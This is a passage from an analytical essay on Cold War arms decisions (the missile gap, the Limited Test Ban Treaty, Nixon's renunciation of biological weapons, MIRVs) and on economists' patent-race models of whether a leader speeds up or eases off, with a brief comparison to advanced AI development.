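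Gilpatric was recalling events from decades earlier, and the documents suggest that officials became sure more slowly than he remembered. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBMs. In an annex to that estimate, the CIA (1961) admitted that missile counts relied much more than bomber counts on indirect evidence and insights into Soviet military thinking. Satellites then photographed two launch complexes in June and July.

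On 21 September the agencies issued a new estimate, published in the U.S. State Department's historical documents as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force dissented again, estimating that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

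The table compares successive forecasts of Soviet launchers with the number the CIA later established. The American column shows the number of land-based missiles at the end of each year, rounded because published totals differ slightly.

| Year | Forecast of February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Forecast of September 1961 | Actual Soviet launchers, mid-year | American ICBMs, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
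| 1960 | 35 | – | – | 4 | about 10 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 | 4 | about 60 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | – | 38 | about 200 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 | about 600 |

One published comparison gives the United States about 40 missiles in 1961, against 4 for the Soviet Union, and over 1,000 by 1965. The 1961 figures fit these records, because the American total passed 40 during that year. The 1965 figure is right only if it includes submarine missiles, because the United States had roughly 850 land-based missiles at the end of that year. The history blog Weapons and Warfare gives 20 operational Soviet ICBMs and 160 American ones in October 1962. Its Soviet count is lower than the CIA's figure of 38 launchers for mid-1962, perhaps because some launchers had no missile ready to fire. The United States was well ahead on any of these counts.

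Soviet medium-range missiles narrowed the lead. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within range of America's allies in Europe.

### Telling Moscow

For about a month after the September estimate, Washington had a nearly one-sided information advantage, because Khrushchev could still hope that his bluff was working. Kennedy chose to end that advantage. On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that an enemy who provoked American retaliation would be destroying itself. After listing the American forces, he claimed that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first, according to the extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* also quotes him hinting at the source of this confidence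 by saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Kremlin boasts.

Kennedy read the speech in advance, and his national security adviser wrote parts of it. Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the administration wanted to warn Khrushchev off West Berlin, which he was threatening to cut off from the West, and to persuade the European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Neither aim was possible while the lead stayed secret. McNamara later made the general point when he said, "It isn't enough for us to have the force" (quoted in The Press, *U.S. Nuclear Power*, 1967).

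The White House also studied a more aggressive use of the lead. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a top-secret memorandum of 5 September 1961, the presidential aide Carl Kaysen argued that the existing war plan might not suit the Berlin crisis and examined a smaller surprise attack on Soviet bomber and missile bases. Such an attack was conceivable only because there were so few bases to hit. Kennedy never ordered it, and the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe were one good reason not to.

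At a Communist Party congress in Moscow on 23 October, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered Gilpatric's speech. Weapons and Warfare reports that he called it a "petty speech" and said the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. It also reports that American officials had shown pictures to the NATO allies, expecting Soviet spies to hear of them.

Some historians argue that the exposure helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send medium-range missiles to Cuba. He had plenty of these, and from Cuba they could hit American cities, so moving them was a quick and cheap way to make up for the shortage of ICBMs that Gilpatric had revealed. He wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba.

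There are good reasons to doubt that Gilpatric's speech led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev already knew the state of his own forces, and he did not act until seven months after the speech. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961, which gave him a separate motive to defend the island, and American missiles in Turkey gave him a precedent. Gilpatric himself told WGBH, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, that he had seen the Cuban missiles as an important tactical move that would complicate matters in NATO and Berlin, not as a major strategic one.

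The effect of exposing the gap also can't be separated from the effect of widening it, because Gilpatric announced faster submarine deliveries and greater missile production capacity in the same speech. A Soviet leader who heard that he was behind and would soon be further behind had more reason to take a risk than one whose bluff had only been exposed. The United States did not try disclosure alone, which might have been safer.

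### Why the build-up went on

Most of the expansion consisted of two missiles, the silo-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to fund ten more Polaris submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman. The two top Pentagon officials already believed that America was ahead, if Gilpatric remembered the date correctly. But if the June estimate reflects what officials really thought, Kennedy was still insuring against a missile gap.

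The decisions after September 1961 are easier to interpret. Kennedy did not cut the Polaris programme after the estimate removed its original justification. The navy already had funding for 29 submarines by then, and Congress paid for another twelve in the next two budgets. At 16 missiles each, those twelve carried 192 missiles, twice the number of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963.

Part of the explanation is that missiles take years to build. The September estimate was reassuring about 1961 but not about 1965. The analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. They declined to give a figure beyond that year. In 1961 and 1962 McNamara had to order the weapons he would need in the middle of the decade, so he prepared for what the Soviets might do.

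The armed services wanted more in any case. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first talked of several thousand Minutemen and then asked for 2,000. The Air Force feared falling behind the Navy, whose Polaris programme was moving faster. When Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg toured the missile sites to settle a strike, Air Force officers lobbied him so effectively that he went straight to Kennedy to say McNamara was wrong. The Air Force had also arranged for many congressional staff to hold commissions in its reserve.

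Congress constrained even officials who thought the programme too large. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that Kennedy asked McNamara whether 450 Minutemen would be enough, as one of Kennedy's advisers claimed. McNamara agreed that they would, but said he was requesting 950 because it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. The story is second-hand and suspiciously neat, but it fits the politics of a president who had campaigned on a missile gap. Contractors probably added to the pressure, since the government had just paid for larger factories and a smaller order would have left those factories idle.

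Military doctrine provided another argument for the build-up. In his "No Cities" speech of June 1962, McNamara said that if war came, the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and spare its civilians, a strategy called counterforce. Under this strategy every new Soviet missile is another target, so the number of American missiles needed rises with the Soviet number, without any natural limit. Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, recounts that the generals used his own doctrine to ask for more Minutemen and new bombers, and even to justify striking first. By then McNamara had decided that the build-up had to stop. Strategic forces were taking $15 billion, a third of the defence budget.

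### The cap on Minuteman and McNamara's regret

McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, a decision that Gilpatric said the Air Force "found very hard to take". To defend it, he needed a standard that would not keep rising as the Soviets added weapons. He used assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would kill more than a third of its people and destroy half its industry. The American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons of about that size, over five times as many.

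The cap showed restraint compared with what the Air Force wanted, but it allowed a larger force than deterrence required, by McNamara's own figures, and a far larger one than the Soviet Union had when he took office. The United States led by about 60 missiles to 4 in 1961 and went on to build 1,000 Minutemen and 656 submarine launchers. Kennedy signed a limited nuclear test ban in 1963, accepting a joint limit on testing while the missile force was still growing.

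In the same speech, in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara conceded that the American arsenal was larger than the country had planned or needed. With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed to build so many weapons. In 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many, and because he could not be certain of their intentions, he had prepared for the worst plausible case. He maintained that the decision had been justified at the time.

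His explanation is only partly convincing. He had good information about the near future, since the September 1961 estimate forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 and the true figure was 91. He lacked knowledge of Soviet plans for the later 1960s, but according to the same estimate there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet settled them, in which case no intelligence could have revealed them. If Halberstam's story is true, better information might also have changed little, since McNamara already knew in private that a smaller force would do.

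The large Soviet force did eventually arrive. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in the 1968 budget year, more than the 514 to 582 in the 1965 intelligence estimate. He tended to see such increases as part of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side builds in response to the other. The American build-up and the humiliation in Cuba may well have hastened the Soviet one. But Penkovsky's warning and the September estimate, which both came before Gilpatric's speech, pointed to a Soviet plan for a large force. American restraint would therefore probably have delayed that force without preventing it.

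McNamara applied the same reasoning to missile defence. The archive summary of the speech, the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), quotes his warning that a heavy American system would drive the Soviets to add enough missiles to cancel it out. He then announced a lighter system directed at China. Time's *The Missing Card* quotes him in the same speech on the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons. By then the Pentagon was also developing missiles with several warheads each, and its lead in launchers had begun to shrink. According to *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a newspaper report in the CIA's files, McNamara had long promised that an advantage of three or four to one would last for the foreseeable future. As Soviet deployment sped up, he promised only a "substantial" advantage.

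## 1963 to 1975: three decisions taken from a position of strength

By 1963 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and McNamara's build-up was still widening the margin. Three times over the next twelve years, American officials who believed their country was stronger decided whether to limit a kind of weapon. They agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and they gave up biological weapons. But they went ahead with missiles that could each hit several targets, although the Soviets could not yet build them.

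### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but leaves underground tests legal. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but the two sides could not agree on inspections, which Washington demanded because a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. The Arms Control Association recounts that on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a limited ban, which would avoid the inspection dispute. Negotiators initialled the text in Moscow on 25 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

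Supporters of a complete ban had argued that it would preserve America's technological lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the armed services, reported this argument to McNamara and rejected it, because they expected the Soviets to cheat with underground tests too small to detect. McCone (1963), the CIA's director, objected in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead in very large warheads, even though America would have three or four times as many missiles.

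Who was ahead depended on the weapon. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), given five days after negotiators initialled the treaty, compared how much explosive force each side could get from a pound of warhead. The figures below are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) per pound.

| Weight of warhead | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| 600 lb | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 lb | 2.5 | 1.3 |
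| 4,000 lb | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 lb | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 lb | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 25,000 lb | no design | 4.0 |

The United States was far ahead in light warheads and behind in heavy ones. The CIA had estimated the Soviet figures from radioactive debris and shock waves, with an error it put at 20 to 30 percent for explosions above 100 kilotons. An error of that size is probably too small to erase the American lead in 600-pound warheads. Below 100 kilotons the error could reach 100 percent, so the American lead in the smallest battlefield weapons was less certain.

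The treaty froze the contest in very large weapons, in which the Soviets led, because nobody could contain such large explosions underground. It left the contest in small weapons open, and the CIA believed that years of underground testing would let the Soviets catch up there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* reached the same conclusion. In technology alone, the treaty was slightly bad for the United States, the overall leader.

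The Joint Chiefs supported it anyway, because they distinguished technological superiority from what they called net superiority, which also counts the number of weapons and the means of delivering them. On that measure they judged the United States clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. McNamara told the Senate that the country had tens of thousands of warheads, which Time's *Defense* estimated at about 33,000. The Defense Department later declassified a total of about 28,000 for 1963, and researchers put the Soviet total for that year at about 4,200. The Chiefs added that they had never considered the very largest bombs important.

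The Chiefs had set four conditions for any limited ban. The Soviets must not have an important advantage that America could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously change the balance of power. Withdrawal must be easy. If a treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it had to bring enough benefits elsewhere. The Chiefs relied heavily on this last condition, hoping that the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

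The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried less about cheating than they had under the proposed complete ban. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they accepted that a treaty allowing underground tests did not require inspectors on Soviet soil. The CIA thought the Air Force's detection network had a good chance of picking up any atmospheric test of five kilotons or more over the Soviet Union or China. A secret test in deep space was possible but would be slow and expensive.

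The Chiefs also wanted four safeguards, which Kennedy accepted:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

They feared most that the treaty would make the West relax. McNamara shared this fear and presented the treaty to senators as "a product of Western strength". According to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*, he called American nuclear forces "manifestly superior" and promised that the treaty would maintain that superiority.

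In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator noted that every witness except Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, believed the United States had nuclear superiority. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and missiles, believed it too, but Time reported that he doubted the country could or would keep its superiority under the treaty. The same confirmed lead thus persuaded McNamara to support a limit and Power to oppose it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, according to FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963).

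Kennedy's *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) presented the treaty as the first concrete result of eighteen years of American efforts to limit the arms race. But it limited the race very little, and roughly two-thirds of America's thousand or so nuclear tests took place after it. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) concludes that the treaty made underground testing routine and helped weapons development. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called disarmament talks a "theater of delusion" and the treaty the outstanding example.

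The treaty reduced radioactive fallout. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that scientists had found radioactive deposits in American wheat and milk in 1959, and public protest against testing had grown. The treaty was a real safety measure because it protected people from a danger created by developing the weapons, but the United States gave up hardly any of its lead by signing it.

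### Nixon and biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had finally succeeded after 25 years when President Nixon ended it. In April 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, started it on 28 May.

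Domestic criticism helped bring about the review. According to the National Security Archive, Laird and his colleagues acted partly because they expected the programmes to be criticised. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army proving ground in Utah that tested nerve agents, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests abroad.

In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, summarised the findings. A small quantity of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict or confine the effects. An enemy would take time to fall ill, so the weapons could not stop an attack. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have done the damage. The staff set out four options, from a full arsenal to research for defence only, and every agency except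 the Joint Chiefs favoured the last.

The United States had no confirmed lead in biological weapons. The staff described intelligence on other countries' biological programmes as very limited. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, briefed the Council on Soviet capabilities in November, but his briefing remains unpublished, according to the State Department's list of the review's documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. America's strength lay in its nuclear weapons, so Nixon could give up biological weapons without knowing how many the Soviets had.

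Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, argued that a strong country should not develop a cheap weapon that others could copy. Few states could afford a nuclear arsenal. If the United States showed how to kill on a similar scale with germs, poorer countries could follow and its costly nuclear advantage would shrink. The staff found that the weapons were relatively inexpensive and within reach of virtually any industrial nation, which supported his premises. Replacing sixteen tons of decaying wheat rust, a crop disease, cost only $800,000 a year. But the staff based their case mainly on the weapons' lack of military value, so Meselson's argument probably reinforced a decision that was already easy.

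The review treated chemical weapons differently. Officials agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical warfare in Europe, and they saw a clear use for an American stockpile, because the threat of retaliation would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemicals but kept about 30,000 tons for retaliation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) directed officials to stop using a single name for the chemical and biological programmes.

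Nixon announced the renunciation on 25 November 1969. In February 1970 he extended it to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stock over the next three years. Nixon also backed a British draft treaty, which became the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans the development and possession of such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

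The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons in secret and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

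American restraint therefore did not produce Soviet restraint. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. The White House staff had written in 1969 that no nation was known to consider germ weapons important to its security, a judgement that later looked wrong. It's harder to show that the renunciation made America less safe, because an American stock of anthrax would not have protected anybody from a Soviet one. Vaccines and detectors would have helped, and Nixon had kept defensive research going.

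### Multiple warheads and the first strategic arms talks

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can attack several targets. Above the atmosphere, its last stage, called a bus, adjusts its course with small rockets and releases the warheads one at a time towards different targets. Earlier missiles with several warheads, such as a version of Polaris, scattered them around a single target.

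MIRVs grew out of the American lead in light warheads. A weapons list accompanying the CIA's 1963 briefing already included a Minuteman with three 250-kiloton warheads. Defending the test ban that August, McNamara told senators that several smaller weapons were a better way to destroy a city than one enormous bomb, because they would swamp the defences. The treaty's safeguards then kept American designers busy with underground tests.

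The United States first flew both of its MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. The Soviets were testing a large missile, the SS-9, with three warheads that Pentagon officials feared could hit separate targets. CIA analysts doubted it, and later evidence supported them. Each side could watch the other's test flights with radar and listening posts, so both Washington and Moscow had a fair idea that America was ahead.

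American officials had reasons to press on. The Soviets had begun to build a missile defence around Moscow and were adding launchers quickly, while McNamara had stopped at 1,000 Minutemen. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* puts the 1968 totals at 1,054 American and 858 Soviet ICBMs, and by 1970 the Soviets had more. MIRVs would let the United States multiply its warheads without building new silos. The eventual force of 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 496 Poseidons with about ten each carried roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 missiles.

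The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. That month the American delegation offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but only with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing.

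Each proposal suited the side that made it. The American proposal would have stopped the Soviets before they had tested a MIRV, while letting the Americans keep what they had learned from almost two years of flight tests. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up on testing while American factories stopped producing MIRVs. Satellites could not have checked what the factories were making or counted the warheads inside a missile in its silo. Flight tests were easier to see, so a test ban could have worked without inspectors, but it would have been fair only before the Americans had tested.

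The demand for inspections may not have been sincere. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting before the talks, Nixon advised raising on-site inspection and said, "if you give it away get something for it". He had some reason for caution, because Helms told the same meeting that the Soviets could very easily neutralise America's means of verification. But the United States never offered to drop inspections in return for a ban on MIRV tests. It put its first Minuteman IIIs into service in June 1970, two months after making its offer.

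The SALT agreements of May 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for five years, which left the Soviets with about 1,600 ICBMs to America's 1,054. The agreements did not limit warheads, and Kissinger defended the unequal launcher totals to Congress by pointing to the American lead in warheads. A critic in The New York Review of Books wrote in 1972 that the wish for technological superiority was the main driver of the arms race, and MIRVs are a good example.

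The American lead lasted about five years. The Soviets first tested MIRVs in flight in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975. Their missiles were bigger, so they could carry more or heavier warheads. The SS-19 carried six, and a later version of the SS-18 carried ten.

This reduced the number of missiles needed for a first strike. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, it must fire 2,000 missiles to destroy 1,000, so it uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. With six warheads per missile, it needs only 334. The technology that had multiplied American warheads thus put the Minuteman silos at risk by the late 1970s.

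Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He had reason for regret, but if the United States alone had held back, the Soviets could still have developed MIRVs. The CIA had predicted in 1963 that underground tests would let them develop light warheads. Stopping both sides would have required a mutual ban on flight tests, probably before August 1968.

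### What separates the three decisions

| | Test ban | Biological weapons | Multiple warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Large in numbers, mixed in technology | Unknown | About five years |
| Military value of what a limit would cost | Low | Low | High |
| Ease of copying | Years of testing | Easy | About five years |
| Could America check compliance? | Mostly | No | Flight tests only |
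| Domestic pressure for restraint | Fear of fallout | Expected criticism, Vietnam | Senate resolution |
| Decision | Limit accepted, testing moved underground | Weapon given up | Weapon deployed |

Military value is the explanation that best fits the three decisions. Officials gave up atmospheric tests and germ weapons, which they thought they could do without, and kept MIRVs, which they thought would offset the Soviet build-up. The ability to verify Soviet compliance fits less well, because Washington renounced germ weapons although it could not check the Soviet programme, and deployed MIRVs although it could have monitored a ban on flight tests. A state that sees no use for a weapon can give it up without caring much whether its rival cheats.

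Biological weapons were easy to copy, which counted against them because other countries could soon have them too. MIRVs were hard enough to copy that the leader could expect several years of advantage, and officials thought less about what would happen afterwards. Like biological weapons, advanced AI models are easy to copy, but officials value them at least as highly as their predecessors valued MIRVs. The decision on biological weapons is therefore a weak precedent for restraint in AI.

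Domestic pressure favoured some restraint in all three cases, but it succeeded only where the armed services had little to lose or received something in return. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs received safeguards. In 1970 a 72 to 6 Senate vote for restraint did not delay Minuteman III.

These cases can't show how often leaders choose restraint. They are well known because two ended in limits and the third in regret, whereas dozens of weapons programmes continued without anybody proposing to stop them. All three involve the same country, the same rival and some of the same officials. With three cases and at least four factors that differ between them, several explanations fit equally well. The cases also don't show what the United States would have done about the same weapon if it had been behind. The nearest comparison is the chemical stockpile, which Nixon kept while he believed the Soviets were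 ahead. But chemical weapons were also more useful on a battlefield than biological weapons, so his decision doesn't isolate the effect of the lead.

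## 1980s to 2000s: economists' race models on whether a leader speeds up or eases off

Economists can vary the lead in a mathematical model while holding everything else fixed, which is not possible with the Cold War cases. From the early 1980s they built models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and the first to succeed wins a monopoly. In older versions, a firm's past research did not improve its current chances, so no firm could be ahead. In newer ones, each firm has a position, observes its rival's position (sometimes after a delay), and chooses its effort again at every step.

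In most of these models, the leader works harder than the laggard but less hard than it would if the laggard caught up.

In these models, a firm that loses the race has wasted its research money, but haste never causes an accident that physically harms anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Drew Fudenberg, one of the pioneers of these models, co-wrote in 2026, identifies this as the difference between its own model and those of the 1980s. The older models can therefore show how fast each side goes and how much slack a lead creates, but not whether a leader would use that slack for safety.

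### Why a laggard gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with a race in which a firm's chance of success rises with its research experience. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the prize is big enough to repay one research programme but not two. The early firm always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The laggard can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once. Even the smallest head start is enough to make it quit, although it could have made the discovery first by luck. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) describes a similar result from a 1985 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, a race without luck in which all but one firm drop out at the start.

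A laggard stays in the race if it has some hope of taking the lead. It could do so through a lucky breakthrough or by moving ahead before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled the second possibility as a race in steps.

Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100. In each period a firm can rest, walk one step at a cost of 5, or sprint two steps at a cost of 20. Neither firm sees the other's choice until both have chosen. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie. Firm A has two steps to go and firm B has three.

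If A were sure that B would quit, A would walk, because walking is cheaper. But then B could sprint and draw level. If A expected B to sprint, A would sprint too and win at once, and B would have wasted 20. Because its rival could exploit a predictable choice, each firm chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

If B draws level, each firm has one step left. Both then sprint, and each expects 100/2 − 20 = 30. Sprinting to catch up costs B 20 and leads to that 30 if A walks, but to nothing if A sprints. B is therefore indifferent between sprinting and quitting when A walks two-thirds of the time. A can guarantee itself 80 by sprinting. If it walks, it gets 90 if B quits and 25 if B draws level, so it is indifferent between sprinting and walking when B quits about 85 percent of the time. At these rates, B wins the race about one time in twenty.

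The general formulas for this position, with *V* for the prize and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the costs of walking and sprinting, are:

- chance that the leader walks = *c*₂ / (*V*/2 − *c*₂)
- chance that the laggard quits = (*V*/2 + *c*₁) / (*V*/2 + *c*₂ − *c*₁)

The table gives average spending in the current period and what each firm expects to gain from the whole race after costs.

| Steps to go (A, B) | A spends | B spends | A expects | B expects |
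|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 2, 3 | 10 | 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 2, 4 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Firm A outspends firm B whenever it is ahead, but it spends less as its lead grows. A one-step lead is worth 50 more to A than being level, and a second step adds only 10, which is why the firms compete so hard when they are level. Once A is two steps ahead, it behaves like a monopolist.

With a lead of two steps, A can safely walk but not rest. If B expected A to rest, B could spend 20 on a sprint and reach a level race worth 30. If A led by three steps, a sprint would still leave B behind, with an expected gain of zero. B would therefore not try, and A could stop for a whole period without endangering its win. A government would need the larger lead to pause for safety, but could slow down with the smaller one.

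A leader's freedom to ease off also depends on how quickly it sees what the laggard is doing. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the delay in observing a rival falls by half, a laggard competes only when it is at most half a step behind. As the delay approaches zero, any lead makes the laggard quit. Good intelligence on a rival therefore lets a leader ease off sooner, while a lead that nobody can monitor from month to month gives less room to do so than its size suggests.

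### Level rivals work hardest

The step race leaves out luck in research and any benefit from finishing sooner, beyond breaking ties. Grossman and Shapiro included both in a model where two firms must each complete two equally difficult stages, and each sees at once when the other finishes one. Each firm chooses the average rate at which its breakthroughs arrive, and each increase in that rate costs more than the one before.

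They could not solve their equations in general, but the equations are easy to solve for particular numbers. The table assumes a prize of 100, a fixed running cost of 10, a further cost equal to the square of the speed, and a discount rate of 1, all within the ranges they simulated.

| Position | Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, no stage finished | 18 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
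| One firm a stage ahead | 20 | 13 | 59 | 7 |
| Level, one stage finished each | 34 | 34 | 32 | 32 |

Each competitor's effort depends on how much its next breakthrough would add. A leader's position one stage ahead is already worth 59, so winning the prize adds 41. When the laggard catches up, the leader's position falls to 32 and winning adds 68, so the leader works harder. The former laggard's effort also rises, from 13 to 34, because its next breakthrough would now win the race instead of only bringing it level.

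Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the laggard and that both speed up when the laggard catches up. They did not prove that a firm speeds up when it takes the lead. Being closer to the finish encourages it to work harder, but its rival's discouragement lets it relax. In most of their simulations where the laggard stayed in the race, the new leader did speed up. The exceptions came when speeding up added little to its costs. The firm that fell behind never sped up in any simulation, although they built an artificial example in which it would.

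The step race gives a different answer because competition with a rival is the only reason to hurry in that model. In the two-stage race, the leader discounts the future, so it wants the prize soon even without a rival. When the laggard drops out, a high discount rate makes the leader more likely to speed up. Similarly, an impatient government, such as one that wants results before an election, might press on with no rival close behind it.

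Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached the same two conclusions in a different model. The leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Neither model includes danger, but if faster development makes a technology more dangerous, both imply that a level race is the most dangerous.

A leader that shares its results with a rival without an agreement on speed brings the rival level, which gives both a reason to go faster. In the example above, if the leader licensed its first result to the laggard, both firms would move to the last row of the table, where they work hardest, and their combined expected gain would fall slightly, from about 66.5 to 65. But Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing raised joint profits in some circumstances, for example when the firms discounted the future heavily.

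Laboratory experiments support parts of this. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired volunteers at random and found the highest average effort among tied players. An earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model of the same name and found only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind. The race also did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened, so people seem less easily discouraged than the theory assumes.

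### When the laggard works harder

Economists also asked what happens when competition has no finishing line. The usual reason a leader stays ahead is that a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together. Suppose a firm earns 10 alone, while two equal firms earn 3 each. If the laggard caught up, the leader would lose 7 and the laggard would gain 3, so the leader is willing to spend more to stay ahead than the laggard is to catch up.

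Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, generalised this argument. Competition tends to move towards the position where the two firms' joint payoffs, after the cost of effort, are greater. The gap can grow or close, depending on the pattern of profits and costs. Costs matter because firms can reach positions where they no longer need to strive. In some numerical simulations, the laggard worked harder than the leader even though every other force favoured the leader. Expectations can sustain this outcome because the pattern of effort and the movement of the gap reinforce each other. It was one possible equilibrium and does not show that laggards generally catch up.

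The gap between leader and laggard may be more likely to close in military competition than in business. For example, security might be worth 4 to each of two level states, but 7 to a leader and 0 to a laggard. The total is then higher when they are level (8 rather than 7). The laggard would gain 4 by catching up and the leader would lose only 3, so the laggard will try harder. Whether a real rivalry fits this example depends on how much a state fears being behind compared with how much it enjoys being ahead.

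### Safe steps and long shots

A competitor can also choose how much risk to take. Suppose the laggard is two steps behind with one round left. A safe project gives one step for certain. A long shot gives three steps with a one-in-five chance and otherwise nothing, so it is worse on average. If both play safe, the laggard loses. If the laggard takes the long shot while the leader plays safe, it has a one-in-five chance of a tie and wins half of ties, so its chance of winning is 10 percent. The leader does better by playing safe, because if it also gambled, the laggard's chance would rise to 16 percent.

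Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader in a race without a fixed end chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, much as a losing sports team attacks because it has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) had already modeled the choice of how much to invest together with the choice of how much risk to take. In that model, the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to take the riskier path. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, found that patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. They also found a condition under which both players gamble when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon dominates.

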